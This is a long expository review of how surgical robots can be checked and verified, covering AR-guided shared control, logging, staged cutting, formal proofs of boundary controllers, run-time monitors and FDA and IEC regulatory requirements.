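An augmented-reality headset draws the planned path in the surgeon's field of view, so the surgeon doesn't have to turn to a monitor. If the headset overlays the path and a virtual bone on the patient, the surgeon can compare the virtual bone with the real one and may notice a large registration error where the bone is exposed. If the headset displays them away from the patient, the surgeon can see whether the drill is following the plan but can't compare the plan with the patient.

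Chen, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human–Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement*, built a system of the second kind. Its headset shows a translucent vertebra at three times its real size, with the planned screw path as a blue cylinder and the drill in white. The user holds a control whose tip lines up with the virtual drill's tip. As the user pushes the control, the robot drills, and the control pushes back with a force based on readings from a sensor at the drill.

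The headset also tracks the user's eyes. The software calculates how much of the last two seconds the user spent looking at things related to the surgery, such as the vertebra or the drill. The robot drills by itself at a set speed of 1 mm per second when that share is above 90%, and gives no help when it is below 10%. Between those limits, the robot's contribution rises steadily with the share. This is meant to keep the surgeon involved, because the robot stops helping when the surgeon looks away.

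Three participants each drilled a 30 mm hole in artificial bone under full robot control, full human control and shared control. The order was random, and participants weren't told which mode was active. For 20 seconds of each attempt, they had to solve arithmetic problems on another screen. Shared control gave the best results on all three measures: how far the drill moved during the distraction, how much its position varied in that time, and how much force the participants applied over the whole task.

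The mini-review cites this result as a sign that surgeons may need several kinds of feedback at once. The result is weak support for that claim, because it comes from only three people, whom the paper does not describe as surgeons. The test also favoured the new system, because Chen and colleagues counted any movement of the drill during the distraction as unsafe. Under full automatic control, the robot kept drilling while the participant did arithmetic, so it was bound to do badly even if it was exactly on the planned path. Once the participant had looked away for long enough, shared control gave no more help than full human control, so it isn't clear why shared control did better.

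A drawback of the two-second window is that the robot's contribution takes 1.8 seconds to fall to zero after the surgeon looks away, and the drill may advance by up to about 1 mm in that time. The system also measures only where the eyes point, so a surgeon can stare at a virtual drill in the wrong place and still receive the robot's full assistance.

Force is potentially the most useful signal in this design because it comes from the bone, not the registration. A sudden drop in resistance could indicate that the drill has broken through. But the software halves the force sent to the surgeon's hand when the robot is in full control, which makes the drop harder to feel. It does this to smooth the transition between robot and surgeon control.

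Augmented reality can also draw attention away from what it doesn't display. According to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, drivers who used an augmented display were less likely to see pedestrians crossing the road. Pilots with head-mounted displays kept closer to their flight path but were more likely to miss unexpected critical events. A surgeon who follows the blue cylinder perfectly might likewise overlook bleeding beside it.

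### Logs for later review

A log can record the robot's movements, the settings, the software version and each approval. It comes too late to help the patient being operated on, but it can help explain an error and protect later patients. George describes a hypothetical hospital where a robot misidentifies tissue during an operation. Nobody can establish who approved the use of the tissue-identification function, whether the surgeon or the algorithm was at fault, or how to report the event to the manufacturer's engineers. The example shows why a log needs to record decisions as well as movements.

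Logs are most useful for finding departures from the plan and patterns across many patients, such as a fault that appears only after a restart. Registration errors are much harder to find, because if the robot stored the nerve in the wrong place, its log will still show the bur 2 mm from the nerve throughout. Comparing the log with a scan taken after the operation would reveal the error. To find a misunderstanding, an investigator would also need a record of what the surgeon expected, which position sensors cannot provide.

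### When the check repeats the error

Suppose someone knocks the reference marker and the forbidden zone shifts 3 mm directly away from the nerve's real position. The preview shows the bur passing 2 mm from the nerve. The headset draws the path in the same wrong place, the robot follows it exactly, and the log records a 2 mm clearance, but the bur actually cuts 1 mm into the nerve. These checks agree because they use the same registration, and their agreement makes the surgeon more confident without adding any evidence.

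This is a serious objection to relying on previews, but it applies only to errors in information the preview shares with the robot. An approach from the wrong side or a collision between the arm and the table will still be visible in the preview. The surgeon needs to know which inputs a check shares with the robot, because the check can't detect errors in those inputs.

A second check catches more of the remaining errors if it is independent of the first. Suppose registration is dangerously wrong in 20 of every 1,000 operations, and one check catches 80% of these errors, leaving four. A second check that also catches 80% leaves 0.8 if it fails for unrelated reasons, whereas a preview based on the same registration still leaves four.

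Independent checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the two checks raises a false alarm in 5% of the 980 good operations, together they interrupt about 96 of those operations to catch 19 real errors. Surgeons who get about five false alarms for every true one may begin to ignore the alarms.

The mammogram experiment suggests that surgeons can also lose their independence if they see a green "accept" before looking at the images. Designers could ask the surgeon to judge first and show the software's result afterwards. This takes a few more seconds, but it makes a disagreement between the surgeon and the software more informative.

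### Independent sensing and staged execution

Surgeons can check the drill's position again using a different method. An X-ray taken with the drill in place shows the metal and the bone in the same picture, so the surgeon can compare them directly without registration. An ultrasound image may show where soft tissue is now rather than where it was on the scan. These checks lose their advantage if the software first aligns the new image with the old plan and shows the surgeon only the combined result. X-rays also expose the patient and staff to radiation, and a single flat image can hide an error in depth.

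The other option is to divide the robot's work into stages and check the result of each before starting the next. In the nerve example, the robot could first stop when it calculates that 5 mm of bone remains in front of the nerve. If the registration was off by 3 mm towards the nerve, 2 mm of bone would actually remain and the nerve would be unharmed. The surgeon could then measure the depth of the cavity from a visible edge of the bone. If the cavity is 23 mm deep instead of the 20 mm planned for this stage, the surgeon knows to register the patient again before going on.

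Cutting in stages lets the surgeon use the first part of the cut to test the rest, and take as long as they need to decide whether to continue. The bone left at each stop has to be thicker than the largest likely error, and the surgeon has to measure something that the robot didn't compute. Too many stops could defeat the purpose, because a surgeon who has pressed "continue" nine times without finding a problem may not look closely the tenth time.

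Some actions, such as cutting a duct, can't be done partway as a test. The robot can instead bring the scissors to the duct and wait for the surgeon's approval before closing them. The endoscope then shows the blades and the tissue in one image, so this check doesn't depend on registration, but the surgeon still has to recognise which tube is which.

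## Formal specifications, proofs and run-time monitors

When a surgeon measures a half-finished cavity, the result applies only to that robot and that patient. Engineers also want to know whether the robot could break the 2 mm rule in any operation. A computer can help them find out only if they give it a formal specification, which is a statement of the permitted behaviour in a language precise enough for a program to decide whether a given behaviour complies.

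### The 2 mm rule as a formula

A common language for this purpose is linear temporal logic, which treats an operation as a list of states, one for each moment at which the system takes readings. Each state records which basic statements are true at that moment, such as "the drill is on". The logic then adds terms for time, including "next", "always" and "until". With the symbol □ for "at every moment", the rule becomes:

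□(distance from tool to nerve ≥ 2 mm)

Gogoladze, Alechina and colleagues, a group based in Utrecht, proposed a rule of the same form for the aorta in *Run-time Monitoring for Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2024). If the readings are 3.1, 2.4 and 2.0 mm, the formula is true. If a reading of 1.9 mm follows, it is false. But it has no truth value until someone has defined the tool, the nerve and the distance between them, each of which can mean several things, as the earlier comparison of robots showed. Two more choices concern the readings:

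- *The moments.* With 25 readings a second, a tool moving at 10 mm per second travels 0.4 mm between one reading and the next.
- *Missing readings.* If the camera loses the tool, the designers have to decide whether the rule counts as kept, broken or unknown.

The logic doesn't help with any of these. It treats "distance ≥ 2 mm" as a single statement that is true or false, and other software has to work out which.

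Even the terms for time can differ from ordinary English. In the section on spoken instructions, the rule applied "until the bone is gone", which seems to translate directly:

(distance ≥ 2 mm) until (bone gone)

In the logic that Gogoladze and colleagues use, "until" also requires the bone to be removed eventually. If the surgeon abandons the operation because of bleeding, the formula is false, even if the bur never came within 10 mm of the nerve.

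Choosing the warning distance is difficult too. Gogoladze and colleagues point out that a warning at zero distance from the aorta would be correct but useless, whereas a warning at 1 cm would often sound when the surgeon is operating safely and needs to be that close. They think a good rule would also depend on the phase of the operation and the tool's speed and direction.

Rules about the surgeon's behaviour are harder still. The group suggests that hesitant movement could be defined as a speed that is above a limit at one reading, below it at the next and above it again at the third. This definition would catch a dip that lasts one reading but miss a longer one, which most people would call hesitation.

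### Modelling a boundary controller

In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (2013), Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues tried to prove that a boundary would hold for every possible movement of the surgeon's hand. They studied the skull-base robot that Xia, Baird and colleagues had tested on cadaver heads.

The surgeon limits this robot with infinite planes, and the tool may move only on the safe side of all of them. Away from the planes, the tool's velocity follows the surgeon's push. Within a slow zone of depth *D* beside each plane, the robot resists more as the tool gets closer, and the tool should stop at the plane.

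In the cadaver experiments, the controller slowed every movement in the slow zone, even movement away from the plane. The designers therefore wrote a new formula that reduces only the part of the velocity perpendicular to the plane:

*v*′ = *v* − (1 − *d*/*D*) × (*v* · *n*) *n*

Here *v* is the velocity the surgeon asks for, *v*′ is the corrected velocity, *d* is the distance to the plane, and *n* is the unit vector pointing towards the safe side. With several planes, the controller corrects for each in turn, starting from the velocity left by the previous correction. The designers had noticed an irregularity where planes met at acute angles, but they did not know whether it mattered in practice.

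The specification was short. For any arrangement of planes, if the tool starts in a safe place, it stays in a safe place however the surgeon uses the robot. In symbols:

safe → [controller] safe

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". The researchers defined "controller" as a hybrid program, which combines the discrete steps of software with differential equations for continuous movement. The program represents the surgeon as a force that can change in any direction. The researchers then had to prove the statement with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

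In the first model, the robot reacts instantly. The researchers proved this model safe for one plane in two dimensions, but could not extend the proof to an unspecified number of planes. The software would have had to run through its whole list at every instant, which no computer can do.

They therefore added a delay between decisions of up to 18.2 milliseconds, the real robot's maximum. This showed that a fast enough tool can cross the whole slow zone before the controller reacts. To cross a 3 mm slow zone in that time, for example, a tool pushed steadily would have to move at about 165 mm per second. Nobody drills at that speed on purpose, but a proof for all inputs has to include a slip of the hand, unless the robot limits its own speed.

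The researchers redesigned the controller to predict the tool's path until the next decision. They distinguished seven kinds of path, four that need no intervention and three that need braking. In one of the three, the tool is accelerating towards the plane and would reach or cross it before the next decision. The controller then slows the tool just enough that it touches the plane at the end of the interval. With this change, the proof for a single plane succeeded.

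### The flaw where two boundaries meet

The proof failed when the researchers tried to extend it to several planes. They could not prove one case, which led them to a counterexample where the correction for one plane pushes the tool through another. This can happen when planes meet at an acute angle.

Suppose planes A and B meet at 60 degrees, and the tool is in the corner, touching both. The surgeon slides it along B at 10 mm per second, which takes it into A.

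1. The controller corrects for A. This leaves a movement of 5 mm per second along A, which heads into B at about 4.3 mm per second.
2. The controller corrects for B. This leaves 2.5 mm per second along B, which heads into A at about 2.2 mm per second.

The controller has now corrected for both planes, but the tool slips out through the corner. Each correction is right on its own, so a test with one plane would not reveal the fault. The cadaver experiments could not have revealed it either, because the robot was using the older formula at the time. *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013) explains a simplified version of the proof to engineers, using a single boundary. It is a good introduction to the method but leaves out the case of multiple boundaries, where the method proved most useful.

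To remove the flaw, the researchers went back to multiplying the whole velocity by a factor between 0 and 1. The new controller calculates a factor for each plane and uses the smallest. Multiplication changes the tool's speed but not its direction, so braking for one plane cannot steer the tool into another. The controller applies the extra resistance of the slow zone only when the tool is moving mainly towards a plane, which lets the surgeon withdraw freely.

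The change also stops the tool when a surgeon tries to slide it along a plane while pressing lightly against the plane, because the factor reduces sideways movement too. The flawed formula would have let the tool slide. The specification required only that the tool stay in a safe place, so the proof would have succeeded even for a robot that never moved.

The final proof covers any number of planes at any angles in three dimensions. It has 156,024 steps and 140 main cases, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it. People still had to write a script describing the proof's structure.

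### What the proof assumed

The guarantee is for "all possible inputs", but only within the model, which makes several assumptions:

- The controller knows exactly where the tool is.
- The tool is a single point, and the planes do not move.
- Velocity is exactly proportional to the surgeon's push. The real robot used a more complicated relation, which the researchers simplified.
- The controller never takes longer than the stated maximum to make its next decision.
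- Between decisions, the force changes at a steady rate, and the controller knows that rate in advance.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because a real controller can only estimate the coming change in force from past readings. A sudden jerk just after a decision could therefore take the tool farther than predicted. The proof covers the algorithm but not the program code that implements it.

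Flat planes also limit what the surgeon can express. The space on the safe side of several planes never has a hole or a dent. If a nerve crosses the middle of the operating area, the surgeon can't fence off just the nerve and has to give up all the space on one side of it. Kouskoulas and colleagues suggest adding and removing planes as the tool moves, which they describe as a further challenge for verification.

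*Towards Safe Robotic Surgical Systems* describes a controller that follows a beating heart, with a proof that the tool's distance and angle to the heart stay within permitted limits. The paper says such proofs are rare because surgical systems are too complex for most available methods.

### Procedures as state diagrams

A surgeon is unlikely to read a proof with 156,024 steps, so researchers at the University of Verona have looked for specifications that both surgeons and machines can follow. In *Modelling of Surgical Procedures using Statecharts for Semi-Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, Falezza, Piccinelli and colleagues use state diagrams. Each box represents a robot activity, and each arrow represents an event that makes the robot switch to another.

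Their diagrams describe a procedure at three levels: phases, the actions within each phase, and basic movements. The only basic movements are waiting, moving, rotating the tool, and opening or closing it. A separate part of the diagram contains "observers", programs that monitor the camera, the forces, the robot's position and the surgeon's speech. Only observers can produce events. This makes it easier to rule out endless loops and deadlocks, in which the robot waits for something that can never happen.

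The researchers modelled the work of the bedside assistant in prostate removal, with two robot arms in the assistant's place. In one phase, the surgeon pulls a catheter out of the prostate and an arm takes hold of it:

1. The surgeon says "left arm grasp the catheter".
2. When the camera detects the catheter, the arm follows it at a distance of 3.5 cm.
3. When the catheter has moved quickly and then stopped, the arm approaches to 1 cm. This also signals to the surgeon what it is about to do.
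4. The arm rotates its tool, opens it, moves to the catheter and closes.
5. It pulls back slightly. If the force exceeds a threshold, the grasp counts as successful and the arm pulls the catheter aside.

Three surgeons tried the system on a silicone model of the pelvis after about 20 minutes of instruction. They carried out 38 runs of three phases, 14 of them with the catheter. Falezza and colleagues describe one run in detail. The catheter exceeded the speed threshold at 28.01 seconds and had almost stopped by 28.61 seconds, and the arm switched from following to grasping, as specified in the diagram.

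The diagram shows a surgeon exactly how the robot infers that they are ready. It also shows how the inference could go wrong, for example if the surgeon stops pulling for a moment to look at some bleeding.

Readable documents can still contain mistakes. In the paper's text, the arm rotates the tool before opening it, but the diagram's key lists the two states in reverse order, probably by mistake. The order would matter on a robot because open jaws sweep through more space when they turn.

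Engineers can verify that a state diagram behaves as designed, but the observers are harder to verify because some of them rely on machine learning. If the camera software mistakes a suture for the catheter, the robot will follow the diagram correctly but move towards the wrong object.

### Planning from rules

A state diagram fixes the order of events in advance. *Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery* (Ginesi, Meli and colleagues, 2020), also from Verona, instead specifies what each action requires and what it changes, and software works out the order. The software uses answer set programming, which searches for a solution that satisfies a list of logical rules.

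The test was a standard training exercise for surgeons, in which two robot arms move coloured rings onto pegs of the same colour. Three rules barred the robot from grasping a ring with a closed gripper, moving a ring sideways while it was on a peg, or putting a ring on an occupied peg. The planner searched for the shortest sequence of actions that obeyed these rules and put every reachable ring on its peg.

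A separate program compared the camera images with the plan. When a ring fell, the program stopped the movement, reported "ring fallen" as the reason and requested a new plan. A person could follow the state of the task and the reason for each change.

Ginesi and colleagues demonstrated the system in three arrangements. In one, the robot replanned after failing to grasp the yellow ring. In another, rings blocked all the coloured pegs, and the robot first moved one to a spare grey peg, a step nobody had programmed. In the third, both arms worked at once. Planning took 0.11 to 0.13 seconds in these arrangements. With four rings that all had to pass from one arm to the other, it took 1.78 seconds, or 8.64 seconds if the planner also had to prefer the nearest ring. The paper shows that the approach can work, but it gives no success rate.

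The planner could use the spare peg because no rule prohibited it. In an operation, a missing rule could likewise let it rest a suction tube on the nerve, as in the earlier example of a spoken restriction.

### Checking a rule during the operation

A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks what is happening now against stated rules, so it doesn't need to predict everything that could happen. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* explains that run-time verification gives precise information about the system's actual behaviour but covers far fewer situations than a proof. Ulbrich, Schreiter and colleagues combine the two by analysing a surgical workflow as far as possible beforehand, so the checks during the operation are quick.

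In 2025 the Utrecht group tested a monitor on a real operation. Intuitive doesn't give researchers access to the sensors of da Vinci robots in clinical use, so the monitor had to rely on the surgeon's video (Gogoladze, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, *Run-time verification of robot-assisted surgery using visual input*).

The researchers first asked 32 surgeons which events a warning system should detect. The surgeons rated the likely benefit of such a system at 4.4 out of 5 on average.

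| Event | Surgeons who considered it relevant |
|---|---|
| Excessive force on tissue | 81% |
| Active energy source too close to a vital structure | 75% |
| Irregular tool movement | 75% |
| Collision with a vital structure | 75% |
| Material left in the body | 66% |
| Heated instrument activated out of view | 63% |
| Inadequate suture | 44% |
| Camera moves away from active bleeding | 41% |
| Instrument moves out of view | 34% |
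| Poor grasp of tissue | 19% |
| Camera not focused on the working area | 9% |

The team chose to monitor instruments moving out of view because that was the easiest to detect, although only a third of the surgeons had selected it. The rule was □(all four instruments in view). The monitor checked it in five steps:

1. A capture card records the video at 25 frames per second.
2. A neural network labels every pixel in the frame as background, anatomy or one of four instruments.
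3. The software counts the pixels for each instrument. More than 50 means that the instrument is present.
4. If all four are present, "in view" is true for that frame.
5. A verification program updates its verdict on the rule and logs the result.

The network had learned general features from more than 4.7 million surgical images. The researchers then trained it further on 879 labelled frames from 32 patients who had part of the oesophagus removed. Because of the hospital's schedule, they tested the monitor during an operation for stomach cancer instead. It ran for 15 minutes and gave the surgeon no warnings.

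Processing a frame took 31 milliseconds on average and 36 at most, within the 40 available. The logic took at most 6.1 milliseconds of that time.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the network's output with an expert's labels on 30 frames.

| Instrument | In view and detected | In view but missed | Absent and recognised as absent | Absent but "detected" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | 20 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
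| Forceps | 10 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Suction and irrigation | 10 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Vessel sealer | 18 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

The network was right in 106 of 120 cases, or 88%. In 3 of the 61 cases where the instrument was in view, the network missed it, which can cause a false alarm. In 11 of the 59 cases where the instrument was absent, the network detected it anyway, which can hide a real violation. Most of the errors with the suction tool were false detections, which would suppress warnings, although Gogoladze and colleagues worry that the tool's low score could produce too many false warnings.

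The monitor checks 25 frames a second, so an error rate of three in 61, if the errors were spread evenly, would cause more than one false alarm every second for a single instrument in plain view. Designers could require an instrument to be missing for half a second before the alarm sounds, but the warning would then come later. The paper reports that violations were frequent, but not how many alarms the system would have given during the 15 minutes.

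Many of those violations were real, which suggests a problem with the rule. According to the expert's labels, the forceps were in view in only 11 of the 30 frames, so even a perfect monitor would have reported a violation in at least 19. Surgeons don't need to see an instrument that nobody is using. They probably want a warning when an instrument is inside the patient but out of view, and the video alone may not show whether an instrument that has left the view is still inside.

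A monitor for the 2 mm rule would also have to allow for the surgeon's reaction time. At 10 mm per second, the tool could travel 0.4 mm before the next frame, another 0.36 mm during processing, and 3 mm more if the surgeon took 0.3 seconds to stop. To preserve a 2 mm margin, the alarm would therefore have to sound when the tool was almost 6 mm from the nerve, and a surgeon removing bone 3 mm from the nerve would hear it constantly. A monitor that stops the robot directly could use a smaller distance, but each false alarm would then interrupt the operation.

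### What each method guarantees

| Method | What it can establish | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a controller | The modelled tool never crosses the modelled boundary | The model, the position readings and the registration |
| State diagram or rule-based planner | The robot takes only the steps that the diagram or rules allow | The software that recognises events |
| Run-time monitor | Whether the readings from this operation broke the rule | The detection of tools and anatomy |

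If registration has put the forbidden zone in the wrong place, the proof of the controller is still valid, but it no longer guarantees that the nerve is protected. A monitor that takes its distances from the navigation system has the same error, and so does a preview. A monitor that uses the camera doesn't depend on registration, but it can't detect a nerve that is still under bone.

The methods are more useful together. The proof by Kouskoulas and colleagues depends on the time between decisions, and a monitor could measure that time and stop the robot if it exceeded the limit. The monitor could also check how far the measured force differs from the predicted force. The robot would then check some of the proof's assumptions during every operation, though not the assumption that the registration is right.

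### Whether the rule is what the surgeon wants

All these methods take the rule as given. Gogoladze and colleagues offer a formula meant to ensure that no gauze stays in the wound. The formula is false whenever gauze is present while the surgeon is suturing, so a surgeon who dabs away blood between stitches would break the rule even if they then removed the gauze. If the software counts gauze as present only when the camera can see it, a piece hidden behind an organ would not break the rule, even though that is the piece most likely to be left behind.

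Showing surgeons examples of what a rule forbids can reveal such mismatches. In *A Formal Approach For Modelling And Analysing Surgical Procedures (Extended Version)*, Sandu, Borgo and colleagues (2024) modelled two stages of prostate removal as sequences of actions and messages between a surgeon, an assistant and a nurse. They added human mistakes, such as an assistant reporting that the clips were on without having applied them. They then used a model checker, a program that searches the possible sequences, to look for any that broke a rule.

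One rule required the nurse to provide clips and the assistant to apply them before the surgeon cut. The rule held as long as nobody made a mistake, but when mistakes were allowed, the program found a clearly dangerous sequence in which the surgeon cut without clips. Another rule required the team to pull certain structures aside and seal the blood vessels before the surgeon cut the tissue containing them. The program also found a violation of this rule, but Sandu and colleagues note that it might be a legitimate shortcut if the tissue was already visible and nothing was bleeding. Only a surgeon can decide whether the behaviour or the rule is wrong in such a case.

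The program reports only one violation at a time, and some are unrealistic. A model of the whole operation was also too large for it to search. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reduces a similar problem for behaviour trees, which are related to state diagrams, by treating a complete pass through the tree as a single step. Its examples include drones and a Mars rover, so it is not yet clear how much this would help with a prostatectomy.

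Once surgeons have agreed on a rule, someone has to control changes to it. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026) proposes that clinicians write the rules for ward robots and that the robots have no means of changing them. Software translates the rules into temporal logic in advance and sends them to the robot at the start of each session. Clinicians therefore don't control the translation, and an error in it would affect every robot that uses the rule.

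## What regulators and standards require

US and EU regulators require evidence that a surgical robot is safe and that people can use it properly. But none of their main rules clearly requires that a surgeon be able to confirm, before the robot moves, what it will do in response to a particular instruction. The EU's AI Act comes closest, although its human oversight requirement will not apply to medical devices until August 2028 and may never apply to robots that only follow fixed rules.

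### The FDA's draft guidance of September 2026

The FDA's September draft guidance describes what the agency wants manufacturers to submit before it allows a surgical robot onto the market. According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), this appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on the subject, more than 30 years after surgeons in California first used a robot in a hip replacement. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers may comply with the law in other ways. A draft has even less force because the agency can still change it.

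Kelly lists the main topics. The table shows, for five of them, what a manufacturer's evidence can establish and what a surgeon may still not know.

| Topic | What the evidence can establish | What the surgeon may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Stability and latency | How steadily and quickly the instrument responds | Whether the software alters the movement as well as delaying it |
| Motion and position control | How closely the instrument reaches the commanded position | Which point on the bur the software steers there |
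| Software | Whether the program meets its specification | What the designers chose when they wrote the specification |
| Labelling | What the manufacturer tells users | Anything the manufacturer thought too obvious to mention |
| Training | Whether surgeons can operate this robot | Whether their habits are safe on another one |

Position control is the clearest example of the problem, because a robot that measures from the centre of the bur could do very well in an accuracy test and still let the edge of the bur touch the nerve. Labelling and training are the obvious places to tell surgeons where the measurement starts, and one sentence in the manual could do this.

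It is unclear which semi-autonomous robots the draft covers. Medmarc says it covers teleoperated, software-controlled systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. The FDA excludes autonomous robots and those operated from outside the operating room, although it notes that some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. A robot that mills bone from an approved plan seems to be covered because it works under supervision, but it might not be, because it is not teleoperated and cuts without the surgeon guiding it by hand.

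The Advanced Medical Technology Association, the US trade body for device manufacturers, asked the FDA in November for guidance that is "more risk based and less prescriptive" (Struck, 2026, *Advanced Medical Technology Association Urges FDA to Make Robotically Assisted Surgical Device*). Industry and patient groups also want narrower cybersecurity requirements, consistency with other FDA guidance, and answers about animal testing and simulation (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*).

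A reasonable argument for flexibility is that a test designed for a console robot may be pointless for a handheld one. But flexibility leaves each manufacturer free to decide what its boundary means. Simulation has a related weakness. Engineers can use a simulator with the same rules as the robot to check whether the robot follows them, but not whether surgeons understand them.

### Autonomous robots and the December workshop

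The FDA's approach grew out of treating the robot as a tool. The Gray Sheet's *Regulate Robotic Surgery Devices By Function, Not Indication, Stakeholders Tell FDA* (2015) reports that manufacturers and physicians at a two-day meeting in 2015 urged the agency to regulate surgical robots like any other surgical tool. The FDA's discussion paper for that meeting, *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), describes devices that enable a surgeon to control and move instruments.

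When the FDA authorised Dexter, a console robot made by Distalmotion, it assessed the device "as a surgical tool" for representative procedures and did not evaluate how the patients' underlying diseases responded. In its record of the decision, FDA (2024), the agency also says that the judgement of an adequately trained surgeon should guide the robot's use. However, surgeons can't use their judgement to correct a rule if they don't know the robot is following it.

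The FDA scheduled its workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 to discuss the robots that the draft leaves out. Medmarc lists terminology, technical considerations, benefits and risks, and future policy among the subjects. According to the FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency wants to understand users' experience better and exchange ideas that could help it weigh benefits against risks. It invited patients, healthcare providers and manufacturers.

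A workshop creates no duties, and any guidance that follows could take years. The FDA took 11 years to go from the 2015 meeting to the 2026 draft. Development is moving faster. In August, the federal health research agency ARPA-H announced up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous robots, including some that would treat strokes from inside the blood vessels.

### When the software changes

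Regulators authorise a device in the form the manufacturer submits, but a robot that learns may change afterwards, as *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery—if regulatory questions addressed* (2026) points out. The analysis, from King's College London, calls for changes to licensing, device classification and monitoring after sale. It also calls for clinical trials to use standard measures of how people and robots work together.

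In the US, the manufacturer of a cleared device needs a new clearance if a software update could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer makes that assessment first and keeps a record of it. The FDA can also authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

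These rules concern whether the device remains safe and effective, which is not quite the same as whether it still does what a particular surgeon expects. Suppose a surgeon knows that the robot measures from the centre of a 4 mm bur, and so enters 4 mm to get a real clearance of 2 mm. If an update makes the robot measure from the bur's edge, which most engineers would call an improvement, the surgeon's usual setting will leave 2 mm too much bone. An update in the other direction could injure the nerve of a patient whose surgeon was used to entering 2 mm.

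The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that the FDA issued in January 2025 would help (FDA (2025)). It recommends an interface that provides important information throughout the device's use, according to King & Spalding's *FDA releases draft guidance on submission recommendations*, and it counts labelling and training as part of the interface. A change in how the robot measures a margin would surely be important information. But MedTech Dive reports that the FDA put this guidance on a list of documents it would finish only if resources allowed, alongside guidance on the human-factors evidence that manufacturers should submit.

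### Generative AI and spoken instructions

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). A surgical robot that relies on a language model to interpret speech would raise many of the same problems as these devices, though the paper isn't about surgical robots in particular. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists several of these problems. Generative AI devices accept open-ended inputs, can respond differently to similar inputs, and may change when someone alters the model, the prompts or the guardrails.

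The FDA proposes to judge risk on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting fully autonomously, and the other from limited to severe consequences if the output is wrong. A function that a clinician supervises continuously would be rated differently from one that acts alone. With a surgical robot, however, supervision lowers the risk only if the surgeon has the time and information to intervene.

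Because nobody can test every possible input, the FDA is considering an assessment loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. The device would first undergo benchmark tests of its knowledge and safety. The manufacturer would then confirm its performance in real or realistic conditions, which could include "shadow deployment", where the software runs beside normal care without affecting it. To test the intent gap fairly directly, researchers could run a speech-controlled robot's software in this way during operations done by hand, record how it interpreted each of the surgeon's requests, and compare that with what the human assistant did.

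Even a good result might not last, because device makers often build on a model that another company owns. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the model's developer may change it. The instruction "Clear the area around the nerve" could then produce a different movement even though the robot's manufacturer had changed nothing. The FDA is considering a voluntary scheme in which model developers would give it confidential information, but device makers would still have to show that their own products are safe and effective.

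The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This approach would handle errors of intent poorly, because incident reports often miss them. In comments on an earlier FDA paper, industry groups had already opposed a new framework for monitoring AI-assisted devices, arguing that existing quality-management rules are enough (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*).

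Comments on the August paper closed on 19 October. It is not guidance, but Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, wants the paper to lead to formal guidance.

The same article mentions a US rule that addresses a question close to the surgeon's. When the FDA decides whether decision-support software counts as a medical device, it considers whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. If so, and if the software meets other conditions, it can fall outside device regulation. But a robot that cuts bone is a device in any case, so its manufacturer gains nothing under this rule by making the robot easier to check.

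### What the standards fix

Manufacturers usually support their applications by following technical standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes three documents that matter here.

| Document | What it is | Where it leaves the 2 mm margin |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Safety and performance requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment | The manufacturer specifies its own performance limits |
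| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Guidance on medical equipment with a degree of autonomy | It helps to describe who does what, but imposes no requirements |
| IEC 62366-1 | A process for finding and reducing usability problems | The manufacturer chooses which uses to study |

None of the three appears to fix the meaning of a boundary or setting across manufacturers. IEC 80601-2-77 builds on IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, and on its concept of "essential performance". The term means a clinical function that would create an unacceptable risk if it fell outside limits the manufacturer specifies. One manufacturer could specify accuracy at the centre of the bur and another at its edge, and both could comply.

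IEC TR 60601-4-1 is a technical report, so it contains only advice. It has a separate category for monitoring, which could help a manufacturer notice that it is relying on the surgeon to monitor something the surgeon can't see.

IEC 62366-1 deals most directly with misunderstandings. It defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The last part fits a surgeon who enters 2 mm and gets no clearance. Under this standard, the manufacturer works through roughly these steps:

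1. Describe the intended users, the setting and the task.
2. Identify the parts of the interface that affect safety and the errors people could make with them.
3. Work out which situations could cause harm.
4. Test early designs and improve them.
5. Evaluate the final design in the scenarios chosen for their risk.

MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* includes testing with representative users as part of this work. Since 2016, the FDA has recommended that the final test include at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If one surgeon in ten misunderstood a setting, a group of 15 would have about a 21% chance of including none of them (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). Even if the group did include one, the test would reveal the misunderstanding only if the task made its effect visible, and cutting a block of plastic with no nerve in it might not.

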